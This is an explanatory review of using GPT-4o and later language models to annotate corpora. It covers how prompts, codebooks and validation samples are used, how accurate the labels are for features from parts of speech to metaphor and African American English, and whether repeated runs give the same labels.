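# GPT-4o as an Annotator of Linguistic Features: Reliability, Validation and Circularity

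## What it means to let GPT-4o label a corpus

A corpus is a collection of texts or transcribed speech that linguists search and count to study how people use a language. Leech (2004), in *Adding Linguistic Annotation*, defined corpus annotation as adding interpretative linguistic information to a corpus. Since 2024, researchers have given part of this work to GPT-4o, OpenAI's large language model. Such a program continues text using patterns from a very large training collection, and if the text is an instruction followed by a sentence, the program can continue it with a label. Some researchers have then used the labels to compare text by language models with text by people.

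The most familiar kind of annotation labels each word with its part of speech. The word *present* can be a noun (a gift), a verb or an adjective, and the label lets a search program distinguish these uses. Syntactic annotation records how a sentence is built. This includes verb frames, which are the sets of arguments a verb takes, as in *loan the kid a book* versus *loan a book to the kid*. Pragmatic annotation records what an utterance does. For example, *okay* can acknowledge, accept or ask for feedback.

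Some linguists don't want such labels. Leech mentions John Sinclair, who preferred to study the bare text because annotation may carry the annotator's predilections and errors into the data. This concern takes a new form when the annotator is a language model and language models also wrote some of the texts.

### Labelling before language models

People labeled fine distinctions by hand. *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models* (Morgan and Flinker, 2025) describes the most comprehensive set of hand-made verb frame counts, for which four trained linguists parsed 200 sentences for each of 281 English verbs. The set still omitted common verbs such as *give* and *put*.

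Parts of speech were easier to automate. Lancaster University developed CLAWS in the 1980s and describes it as the first fully automatic tagger that worked well across genres, with accuracy above 95% in most cases. Leech put the maximum accuracy of automatic tagging at 95% to 98%, and teams of editors might spend thousands of hours correcting the remaining errors. This was too expensive for the 100-million-word British National Corpus, so about 2% of its tags remained wrong.

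Two other kinds of program extended the range of features that could be labelled automatically. Rule-based systems search for patterns that a linguist has written down. Trained parsers, such as the Berkeley Neural Parser, learn from thousands of sentences that people have already analysed, so every new language or phenomenon needs new training data and someone with the skill to use it. Neither kind works well for features that have no fixed wording, such as apologies, which need not contain the word *sorry*. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of LLM-assisted annotation for corpus-based pragmatics and discourse analysis*, note that such features still required slow and error-prone manual coding. In their test on apologies, GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, was nearly as accurate as a human coder.

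In *Large corpora and large language models*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025) wanted to study the evaluative use of the verb *consider*, as in *they consider him intelligent*. A search of one web corpus returned 18 million instances of the verb, but only 11.5% of a random sample of 200 were evaluative. A pattern search does not reliably isolate the evaluative uses, because long phrases can separate the verb from the evaluation, as in *considered by the doctors and nurses to be particularly demanding*.

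### Why researchers took up GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced the model on 13 May 2024. GPT‑4o handles text, images and audio. It matched GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's previous best model, on English text, and was twice as fast and half the price through the API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. OpenAI has since retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT.

GPT-4o was attractive as an annotator because it was cheap, fast and needed no training data. Researchers could describe a category in ordinary English instead of supplying thousands of labelled examples. Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, returned to the verb *consider* with the newer GPT-5 and obtained 143,933 classifications in under 60 hours for about $104. They estimate that a person working at ten seconds a line would have needed at least 400 hours.

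The prevalence of this practice is easier to judge in social science than in linguistics. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 computational social science papers from 2022 to 2025, on tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Over 80% of the papers use GPT models, and 85 of the 93 (91.4%) recommend language models for annotation, some only under certain conditions. Yet 48 of the papers that recommend them disregard validation, and only a handful mention the risk of false conclusions in later analysis. The reviewers selected papers that test language models as annotators or give guidance on using them, so the percentages describe published advice, not how many researchers follow it. They also do not show how much of the GPT use is GPT-4o.

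### The procedure, step by step

Researchers first choose a feature and the unit to label, which may be a word, a sentence or a whole dialogue. In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) chose eight features of learners' English, including tense agreement, modal verbs and speech acts. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) add that the text must contain the evidence for the label. A social media post, for instance, may contain too little evidence of a personality trait for any annotator to detect it.

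A codebook contains the written definitions and rules that annotators use to assign labels. Most of it covers borderline cases, such as whether *New York* is one proper noun or two, and whether *Fifth* in *Fifth Avenue* is a proper noun at all. Linguistics has no neutral authority to settle such questions, so Leech defines a correct label as one that the annotation scheme allows. An accuracy figure for GPT-4o is therefore always accuracy under some codebook.

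An invented sentence shows the two common forms of label:

> **[Could]** you send Maria the draft before Friday?
>
> Span label: *Could* = modal verb
> Category label: whole sentence = request

A span label marks a stretch of words, and the annotator has to find where it starts and ends. A category label assigns a whole unit to one of several classes. Here the sentence is a question in form but a request in function, so an annotator without a rule about which of the two decides the label could defend either one.

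The researcher then turns the codebook into a prompt, the text that instructs the model. It usually contains the definitions, a few worked examples and the required output format. Morin and Marttinen Larsson also included a test for doubtful cases. If *to be* fits after the object without changing the meaning, the use is evaluative, as in *I consider him to be my best friend*. Small gaps in a prompt can matter a good deal. Fang and colleagues used a language model to score the specificity of students' study goals. On ten conversations, its agreement with experts was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's stated reasons included whether a goal was measurable and actionable, which the researchers had not meant to score. After several revisions of the prompt, agreement reached 0.89.

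A script now sends the sentences to the model, often in batches to save time and money. Batch size also affects the results. When Morgan and Flinker sent GPT-4o several hundred sentences at once, the reply omitted a large proportion of them, so they settled on sets of 100 or fewer. Morin and Marttinen Larsson chose the same limit for GPT-5 after finding that performance declined beyond roughly the hundredth line of a longer batch.

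GPT-4o replies in text, which the script has to parse into a table of labels. A model that should return the number 2 may return "two" or a full sentence, so many researchers enforce a fixed format. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a structured record of each annotation, with the type of feature, the sentence, the marked words, a rationale and a judgement of grammatical correctness. Morgan and Flinker also had their script check that every phrase GPT-4o labelled occurred in the source sentence, to guard against invented material.

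Before counting anything, the researcher has people label part of the data, the validation sample, and checks GPT-4o's labels against theirs. The researcher treats these human reference labels as correct. Fang and colleagues advise keeping the validation sentences out of the prompt and out of its development, since a prompt tuned on the same sentences will look better than it is. Studies differ in how they run the check. In the study by Gao and colleagues, three volunteers reviewed GPT-4o's annotations for 15% of the dialogues and judged 84.1% of them correct. The researchers then improved the prompts for the weakest features and held a second review.

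What remains is counting: how many modal verbs per thousand words, or what share of sentences are requests.

### Comparing human text with model text

The same procedure can be used to compare human and model texts. The researcher labels both sets under the same codebook and compares the frequencies. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. They took interviews with learners of English from seven language backgrounds, had five language models imitate such learners, and measured how much the imitations differed from the human pattern on each feature.

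*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, October 2026) applies the design to the structure of an argument. It compares the introductions of 76 linguistics articles with 608 counterparts written by four models. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, divided every introduction into rhetorical moves, using a codebook with three: presenting the field, pointing to a gap in it, and announcing the study that fills the gap. At least one move was missing from 28% of the human introductions, while the generated ones almost always contained all three.

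Sadallah and colleagues argue that using one annotator for both human-written and generated text removes the annotator as a confound. This is partly right, because two annotators could disagree about what counts as a gap, while one applies the same prompt throughout. But a single annotator can still be better at one kind of text than the other, and they compared its labels with human labels only on human-written introductions. They also offer some evidence that doesn't depend on the labels. A reader who knew the scheme told originals from generated versions in 108 of 120 blind judgements, relying mostly on structure, but this reader had already seen a summary of the corpus findings.

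A language model can play three roles in such a study. As *generator*, it writes the text that the researcher wants to examine. As *annotator model*, it assigns the labels. As *checker*, it helps to judge whether those labels are right, for example by drafting reference labels that people then verify. Fang and colleagues recommend using a different model for this shortcut if possible. Morgan and Flinker kept the roles separate, though they used two models from the same family. The smaller one, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the sentences, GPT-4o labelled their verb frames, and counts made earlier by human linguists served as the check. In other studies, including that of Gao and colleagues, the annotator model is also one of the generators.

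### Are the labels right, and equally right for both kinds of text?

Every comparison of this design depends on the answers to those two questions, and a single accuracy figure is not enough to answer either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people and an annotator model have both labelled the same 1,000 sentences for requests.

| | People: request | People: no request |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator model: request** | 80 | 45 |
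| **Annotator model: no request** | 20 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the annotator model labels as cases, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it labels as non-cases, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Linguists often report sensitivity as "recall", together with precision, which is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

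Overall accuracy in this example is 93.5%, but the annotator model counted 125 requests where people found 100. Non-requests are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them adds more false requests than the 20 real ones the model missed. The 84.1% that Gao and colleagues report is also a single figure for correctness, which does not separate missed features from false ones.

Human reference labels also have limits. Leech thought that even careful editors would not get beyond 99% to 99.5% on parts of speech. Humans do far worse on rhetorical structure. In the study by Sadallah and colleagues, trained human annotators matched the expert labels with an accuracy of 0.752, and the annotator model reached 0.694. When people agree only three times in four, some apparent model error is disagreement about the codebook.

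The second question requires two versions of the table, one for human text and one for model text, because if the error rates differ between them, the counts can differ even when the texts do not. Fang and colleagues likewise advise drawing the validation sample from each group in any comparison of groups.

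## How accurate the labels are for different linguistic features

The published tests only partly support the idea that accuracy falls as labels move from form to meaning. Accuracy varies just as much with the language of the text and with how many decisions the model has to make at once. Meaning might be harder to label because a metaphor depends on what the writer meant, whereas a word's part of speech often shows in its ending and its neighbours.

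The models also get different amounts of help in different tests. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt adds some labelled examples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled text, which changes the model. A fine-tuned GPT-4o's score is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the version that most researchers use.

### Parts of speech and dictionary forms

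Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero (2026), in *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages*, tested GPT-4o on Ancient Greek, Classical Armenian, Old Georgian and Syriac, in texts from the fourth to the fifteenth century. GPT-4o had to give each word a part of speech and a lemma, the form under which a dictionary lists it, such as *go* for *went*. The prompt listed about 60 permitted tags and included up to 500 labelled words as examples. The researchers scored the output on about 300 words per language from text similar to the examples, and on about 300 more from a different work. These are GPT-4o's accuracies on the different work:

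| Language | Part of speech, no examples | Part of speech, 500 examples | Lemma, no examples | Lemma, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greek | 81.1% | 93.7% | 89.1% | 94.2% |
| Classical Armenian | 78.1% | 87.1% | 67.0% | 76.1% |
| Old Georgian | 75.4% | 84.2% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| Syriac | 39.6% | 71.1% | 25.4% | 64.1% |

With 500 examples, the Greek result approaches the 95% to 98% that Leech considered the limit of automatic tagging. The Syriac result is more than 20 points lower on the same task with the same model. Nearly half of the Syriac test words contain more than one unit, such as a preposition joined to a noun. The codebook requires the annotator to separate these units with a special symbol and label each one. When a model misplaced the symbol, the columns of its output table could become misaligned, and the formatting error was then scored as a linguistic one. Vidal-Gorène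 and colleagues noticed this problem in what they call a very limited manual review, so it is unclear how much of the gap it explains.

Examples helped more when they resembled the text being labeled. GPT-4o's part-of-speech accuracy reached 86.3% on Syriac text similar to the examples, but only 71.1% on a different work. A researcher who takes both the examples and the validation sample from one text may therefore overestimate accuracy on the rest of the corpus.

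Small differences in these tests mean little, because a score of 71% on 300 words has a margin of error of about five percentage points in either direction. Mistral Large scored 72.8% on the same Syriac words, getting only five more right than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o also did much better than PIE, a tagger the researchers trained on up to 5,000 labelled words. PIE's best part-of-speech score on a different Greek work was 47.6%. The gap reflects PIE's shortage of training data, and GPT-4o's advantage is greatest where very little text has been labelled. In earlier research with larger corpora, PIE had exceeded 92% on Armenian, Georgian and Syriac.

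*Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (Matsuda, Ma and Asahara, 2025) provides the most solid figure for modern English. Matsuda and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and tested it on 2,077 English sentences from the web. It tagged parts of speech with 98.5% accuracy, compared with 97.5% for UDPipe, a conventional trained tool. The language models they examined, including the smaller GPT-4o-mini, tagged parts of speech well almost from the start of fine-tuning, and they suspect that the models' original training data already contained such tagging. If that data included this well-known test collection, the score would overstate accuracy on a new corpus.

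### Full sentence structure

Tagging takes one decision per word, while a dependency parse takes several that must be consistent with one another, because it links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. In *The dog chased a cat*, *dog* depends on *chased* as its subject. Researchers report the share of words linked to the right word, and the lower share that also have the right relation. They take the correct answers from a treebank, a corpus in which people have produced or checked the parse of every sentence.

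Coppola (2026) reported in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* that GPT-4o, with a zero-shot prompt, attached only 12.4% of words correctly, compared with 91.3% for the Stanford parser. Coppola concluded that language models cannot produce exact parses directly and need a formal grammar for that step.

This figure is too weak to rely on. Coppola gives no sample size for the parsing test, and the related test of part-of-speech tagging used only 25 sentences. The same tagging score, 89.6%, appears under GPT-4o-mini in one table and under GPT-4o in another, so it is unclear which model produced the parses.

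Larger tests on the English Web Treebank, which Matsuda and colleagues also used, gave different results. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026) ran two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, on all 2,077 test sentences. The table compares their scores with those of the fine-tuned GPT-4o and two trained parsers.

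| Model and method | Right attachment | Right attachment and relation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 75.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, three similar examples | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| Stanza, trained parser | 90.7% | 88.0% |
| UDPipe, trained parser | 93.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 95.2% | 93.5% |

The two teams used different versions of the treebank and somewhat different scoring methods, so gaps of a few points between their results are not informative. The 75% score without examples is still far above 12.4%. Neither of the prompted models is GPT-4o, but their scores make it implausible that Coppola measured a general limit of language models. The format may explain part of the difference. Afridi and colleagues supplied each sentence as a numbered list of words, whereas a model that has to number the words itself can misnumber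 one and then attach every later word wrongly.

Prompted models are still much less accurate than trained parsers. The best prompts included three examples from treebank sentences with a similar sequence of parts of speech. These examples raised the score for attachment and relation together more than the score for attachment alone, which suggests that they mainly taught the models how the treebank names relations.

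Matsuda and colleagues closed the gap by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 12,544 parsed sentences, which cost about $430. The model assigned parts of speech first, then attachments, then relations. In a trial with GPT-4o-mini, the score for attachment and relation was 93.5% with this order and 91.4% when the model did everything in one step. Unlike tagging, attachment improved only gradually during training, so the models seem to have learned it from the parsed sentences. A linguist who has that many parsed sentences can also train a free parser. Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned in the same way, slightly outperformed GPT-4o.

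Models have similar trouble with phrase-structure trees, which group words into nested phrases. In *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 with five examples in the prompt. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. On English newspaper text, GPT-4 scored 73.4 out of 100 and the Berkeley parser scored 95.8. On Chinese, GPT-4 scored 44.7 and the parser scored 90.7.

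GPT-4's trees were typically too flat, with several words directly under one phrase where the treebank groups them into smaller phrases within it. The models also sometimes added words that were not in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues then searched GPT-4's trees for patterns absent from the treebank, showed the model similar treebank examples and asked it to correct its own trees. This raised the English score to 83.5. The improvement therefore depended on human-made trees, which were used to find likely errors.

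### One construction at a time

Models do much better when the researcher asks about a single construction. Coppola gave GPT-4 twenty sentences in which a prepositional phrase could attach in two places, as in *she saw the man with the telescope*. GPT-4 chose the correct attachment in 19 sentences, and the Stanford parser did so in 10. The sample is tiny, but the task shows why structure and meaning are hard to separate, since readers often need knowledge of the world to tell which reading is plausible.

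In a further test on the same sentences, Coppola asked GPT-4 for a general critique of a parse, and its judgments were right half the time, no better than chance. When the prompt named the prepositional phrase to examine, accuracy rose to 95%.

Morin and Marttinen Larsson obtained the strongest result in this section, for the evaluative use of *consider*. In their first study, they corrected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, in a chat until it applied the criteria well. It then classified over 90% of 102 new lines correctly.

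The second study used a single GPT-5 prompt containing all the criteria to label 99,406 lines of American English from the 1820s to the 2010s. GPT-5 first decided whether each use of *consider* was evaluative. It then sorted the 44,527 evaluative lines by what introduces the evaluation: *as* (*consider him as intelligent*), *to be*, or nothing.

Morin and Marttinen Larsson checked a sample from every combination of decade and genre that contained the verb. The labels were correct for 1,440 of 1,454 lines (99.0%) in the first task and 1,416 of 1,428 (99.2%) in the second. Sensitivity in the first task was 99.5% and specificity was 98.6%.

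GPT-5 made few errors. In the first task, 11 of the 14 were non-evaluative uses of *consider* that it had labelled evaluative. One was *I know people consider all mediums alike*, where *alike* is in the position of an evaluation but modifies the verb. Nine of the 12 errors in the second task were lines that the first task should have filtered out. GPT-5 made no errors on the 246 lines with *as*, which explicitly marks the category.

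Correcting all the errors in the sample would change the share of any variant by at most 0.11 percentage points, so they hardly mattered for this study.

GPT-5 recognised evaluative uses of *consider* more accurately than GPT-4o tagged parts of speech in Georgian, even though recognising an evaluation is partly a judgement of meaning. The two results also differ in language and model, so they do not isolate the effect of the task. The *consider* prompt also had advantages over a general tagging prompt, because it asked for one choice per line and warned about confusing patterns that the researchers had found in preliminary tests.

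### Metaphor and other judgements of meaning

Metaphor is a harder test of meaning. An annotator has to decide whether the reader understands an expression by comparing it with something more concrete, as when a reviewer calls a film a sunken ship. In *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models*, Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025) review earlier tests whose scores range from good to very poor:

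- Puraivan and colleagues (2024) selected the word to judge in each of a set of Spanish sentences. Average accuracy peaked at 88.3%, and GPT-4o was no better than the older GPT-4 Turbo.
- Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan (2024) asked GPT-4o to find the metaphorical words itself in textbook examples of metaphor. It found all of them in 74% of the sentences, but it also tended to label literal words as metaphorical.
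- Liang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to find every metaphorical word in sentences from an established metaphor corpus. Its best F1 was only 30.4 out of 100, while older models trained for the task scored close to 80.

These tests used different data and measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. They do show that an accuracy figure for metaphor is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had to find the candidates or only judge them.

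Fuoli and colleagues set a more realistic task, asking ten models to mark every metaphorical expression in complete film reviews. Human coders had already marked 2,599 such expressions in 94 reviews totalling about 59,000 words. The researchers scored the output word by word, so a model earned partial credit for marking only part of a phrase.

OpenAI's o3, a model built to reason in steps before answering, reached a median F1 of 0.73 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with instructions alone. Access to the full codebook, despite its detailed rules and many examples, raised the score only to 0.74, while worked examples with explanations raised it to 0.76. GPT-4.1 mini scored highest, at 0.79, after fine-tuning on 80% of the reviews.

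GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the worked examples but was not one of the annotators. The researchers made only two minor changes to its explanations. Explaining why a given phrase is a metaphor appears to be easier than finding the metaphors in a long text.

The researchers then examined disagreements between the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and the human coders in 19 reviews. The model often missed metaphors so common that readers barely notice them, such as *the very near future*, which describes time in terms of space. It also missed cases of personification. It wrongly marked *join the list* as a metaphor in a review that compared several bad films, because the reviewer had literally listed them.

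The fine-tuned model missed more metaphors than it wrongly marked, whereas GPT-4o marked too many in the test by Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan. Researchers therefore cannot assume that language models will all overcount or all undercount metaphors. Changing the model or prompt could raise or lower the number of metaphors found in the same texts.

Accuracy also varies among labels for what a text does. In the study by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 came close to a human coder on apologies, which often contain a recognisable phrase. GPT-5.5 did much worse on the rhetorical moves that Sadallah and colleagues studied. A move can run over several sentences and has no fixed wording, which may affect accuracy more than the fact that it concerns use instead of form.

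### Features of African American English

Most of the English tests above use standard written English. African American English has grammatical features that the standard variety lacks, and tagging them tests whether a model follows a definition or reacts to surface signs. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (Porwal, Rozet and colleagues, 2025) examines two of these features. Habitual *be* marks a repeated action, as in *I be in my office by 7:30*. Multiple negation uses two or more negative words in a clause to express a single negation, as in *I ain't step on no dog*.

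The model tested was GPT-4o-mini, not the full GPT-4o, and the sentences came from interviews with speakers of the variety. Every sentence contained either *be* or a negative word, so the model could not succeed just by spotting that word.

The test set for habitual *be* had 7,739 sentences, about half of which contained the feature. GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 0.67 without examples and 0.74 with a few, while a model the researchers trained for this task reached 0.92. The examples raised sensitivity from 65% to 86% but lowered specificity from 70% to 63%, so they improved F1 partly by making GPT-4o-mini more likely to label any *be* as habitual. The researchers generated about 3,500 of the habitual sentences on the pattern of real ones, so nearly half of the test set is synthetic.

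On the 198 test sentences for multiple negation, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.95 without examples and 0.82 with them. With examples, its precision fell from 0.78 to 0.47, so more than half of the sentences it labelled as multiple negation did not contain it. A simple program that looks for two negative words within one clause had an F1 of 0.99.

Porwal and colleagues report inconsistent figures for this test set. They write that 162 of the 198 sentences contained multiple negation. On such a set, the 100% sensitivity and 94% specificity they report for the prompt without examples would give a precision of about 99%, not 78%. Their scores fit a set in which only about 37 sentences had the feature. With either count, the errors for this prompt are false positives, but the exact precision is not a safe guide to other corpora.

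The researchers attribute many of these errors to surface cues. GPT-4o-mini seemed to count negative words without checking whether they belonged to the same clause. It also labelled *Because he ain't been back to finish yet* as multiple negation, though the sentence has only one negative word. Another false positive contained *we was*, a different non-standard feature. Porwal and colleagues suspect that any departure from standard written English makes the model more likely to report the feature it was asked about. They present this as an observation from examples, with too little evidence to establish it.

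If they are right, the model is not simply treating the dialect as standard English, because that would make it overlook dialect features, and here it finds too many. A linguist who relied on these labels would overestimate how often speakers use multiple negation, especially speakers who use other non-standard forms.

Some features have no word that the model could use as a cue. For example, speakers of African American English can omit a form of *be* or the *-s* in *she walks*. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tests models on both. Its prompt defines each feature, gives an example, and requires the model to quote the shortest stretch of text that contains the feature. If a word is omitted, the model has to quote the phrase with the gap. These quotations make errors easier to diagnose. If the model quotes only *ain't* as multiple negation,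 for instance, a reader can see which word it mistook for that feature.

### Errors that recur across features

Reliance on surface resemblance also explains errors outside the dialect. GPT-5's mistakes with *consider* mostly came from phrases that looked like evaluations, and GPT-4o-mini's mistakes with negation came from clauses that looked like multiple negation. Both models applied the label too often. This was not the case for metaphor, where the fine-tuned model missed more metaphors than it wrongly added.

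There is some evidence, though not from English, that models tend towards a standard variety. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues found that in Classical Armenian, models sometimes replaced the historical spelling with the reformed modern one. This matters most for lemmas, because a lemma with the wrong spelling is a wrong label.

Models sometimes add text that is not in the source, a separate problem that no codebook can prevent. Besides the extra words in GPT-4's parses, Google's Gemini 3 Flash inserted English words and even Chinese characters into Arabic sentences. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) attributes 56% of Gemini's errors in dividing the text into units to such insertions. Using a script to compare the output with the source, as Morgan and Flinker did, can catch these insertions but not wrong labels on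 real words.

### Newer models and disputed categories

The Arabic study also shows how well newer models label grammatical form. Adel and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to label each word for 14 grammatical features, including part of speech, gender and case. With no examples, GPT-5.2 got all 14 right for only 39.7% of the words in about 2,000 newspaper sentences. Its average F1 on the separate features was 89.9 out of 100, but small errors on each feature add up quickly. A model that was right 95% of the time on each of 14 independent features would get all of them right for only 49% of words.

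When GPT-5.2 was given ten labelled sentences similar to the one it was analysing, its tagging accuracy rose to 86.2%, still below the 96.3% of a trained Arabic tagger. In dependency parsing, Gemini 3 Flash with similar examples got both attachment and relation right for 88.2% of words, close to the best trained parser's 89.3%. But the examples came from large treebanks, so the method needs much of the human labelling that language models were supposed to save.

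It is harder to say how much newer models improve on GPT-4o itself. Adel and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and the better metaphor scores come from a different codebook and different texts. The clearest like-for-like evidence comes from Morin and Marttinen Larsson's preliminary tests on *consider*, in which GPT-5 was substantially more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

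Some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement about how to define a category. The Arabic word for *students* is feminine singular in form but masculine plural in function. The correct label under the codebook is the form, but Gemini 3 Flash often gave the function, which a grammarian could defend. On case, the tagger's lead came almost entirely from words labeled "undefined" in the codebook. Without them, the two systems were nearly equal, at 98.6% and 98.4%. Coppola likewise attributed many of the part-of-speech errors in English to differences of convention.

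Even trained people do not always mark the same expressions as metaphors. Fuoli and colleagues cite chance-corrected agreement between human coders of 0.56 to 0.70 under one widely used procedure and 0.74 to 0.88 under its successor, and their own coders reached 0.85. These figures are not directly comparable with the models' F1 of 0.73 to 0.79.

Each score should therefore be compared with a human result on the same codebook. An accuracy of 0.70 would be poor for parts of speech in English, but it is not far below what trained annotators achieved for rhetorical moves.

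## Whether the same annotation can be repeated

An accuracy score describes the labels that one version of a model produced from one prompt on one occasion. Another researcher repeating the annotation may rerun the same prompt, reword it, or have to use a later model because the provider has withdrawn the original. GPT-4o's labels can change in all three cases, for different reasons. OpenAI plans to shut down the last GPT-4o snapshots (dated, fixed versions of the model) on 14 January 2027, after which most researchers will be unable to test the first two cases.

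### Running the same prompt again

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. For a borderline sentence, these might be 0.55 for *request* and 0.45 for *question*. A sampling step then picks a token at random, and the temperature setting controls how often a less likely one is chosen. At temperature 0, the most likely token should be chosen every time.

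Some models still give different answers at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draws (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024, *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes most of this variation to servers processing requests from many users in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the servers are, and it affects the order in which the computer adds long lists of numbers. Because the computer rounds as it goes, the order can change the total. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, but to 101 when the two small numbers are added first.

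Such differences are tiny, so they matter only when the model gives competing labels similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across processors, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The labels that change when an annotation is repeated should therefore mostly be those of borderline sentences.

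To measure the variation, a researcher runs the prompt several times on the same sentences and treats each run as a separate annotator. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers often take an alpha of 0.8 as a sign of good reliability, but alpha also depends on how common the label is. Suppose two runs disagree on 10 of 100 sentences. If half of all the labels are *request*, alpha is 0.80. If only a tenth are, alpha is 0.45, because two runs that nearly always answer *no request* would often agree by chance. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), a study of argument structure, reports this effect in legal and everyday texts, where raw agreement was highest but one dominant label lowered alpha. For rare linguistic features, reporting both alpha and raw agreement is safer.

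*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reported higher intercoder agreement for ChatGPT than for crowd workers or trained annotators on every task. This comparison favours the model because it sets two runs of one system against two people who may read the codebook differently. In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (2023) had gpt-3.5-turbo sort 234 German website texts into news and other content. Repeated runs agreed at an alpha above 0.9 when the temperature was 0.25. At temperature 1, alpha passed 0.8 only when Reiss took the majority label from five runs.

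Later tests of GPT-4o give mixed results. *TRACES* (2026) used it to label the steps in other models' reasoning, and *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used it to label distorted patterns of thought. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten identical runs in which newer models imitated survey respondents. These runs show how repeatable the models' answers are, although the task was not annotation. The first four rows below give Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure, and the last three give alpha.

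| Model | Task | Agreement across runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reasoning steps | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning steps | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | Cognitive distortions | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | Cognitive distortions | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Survey answers | 0.60 to 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Survey answers | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Survey answers | 0.97 to 0.98 |

GPT-4o was less repeatable than the older GPT-4 on the same task, so a newer model is not always more consistent. GPT-4o's lower scores on that task came at temperature 0.7 and its higher ones at 0.5. Researchers who move to newer OpenAI models may not be able to set the temperature. GPT-5 has no temperature setting, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and it doesn't report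 token probabilities, which would help researchers find borderline cases.

Runs a few minutes apart may also understate the variation. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, sent the same physics question to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 every three hours for about three months, collecting ten answers each time. About 20% of the variance in the average score followed a daily and weekly rhythm. They suspect that providers take measures that lower output quality when servers are busy, but did not test this. One physics question at temperature 1 is weak evidence for the size of the effect in annotation. Still, a researcher who labels all the human texts on Monday and all the model texts on Saturday risks mistaking a difference between days for a difference between the texts. Mixing the two sets would avoid this without requiring more runs.

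Exact repetition is therefore too strict a standard. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) propose in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that a replication should count as successful if its results fall within a margin fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original mean score. This requires the original researcher to run the annotation several times and report the spread.

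### Rewording the instructions

The probability of each label depends on the whole prompt, so rewording the prompt can change the label of a borderline sentence even when the meaning stays the same. Reiss compared two instructions that differed only in using "classify" or "rate" and their related nouns. Alpha between the two sets of labels did not exceed 0.6, even with majority labels from ten runs. Across all 45 pairs of ten instructions, alpha averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.70. One of the ten was a much longer adaptation of the human codebook, so some pairs differed in more than wording. These tests used gpt-3.5-turbo. When Reiss briefly tried some of the least consistent prompts on GPT-4, consistency was much better, though not perfect.

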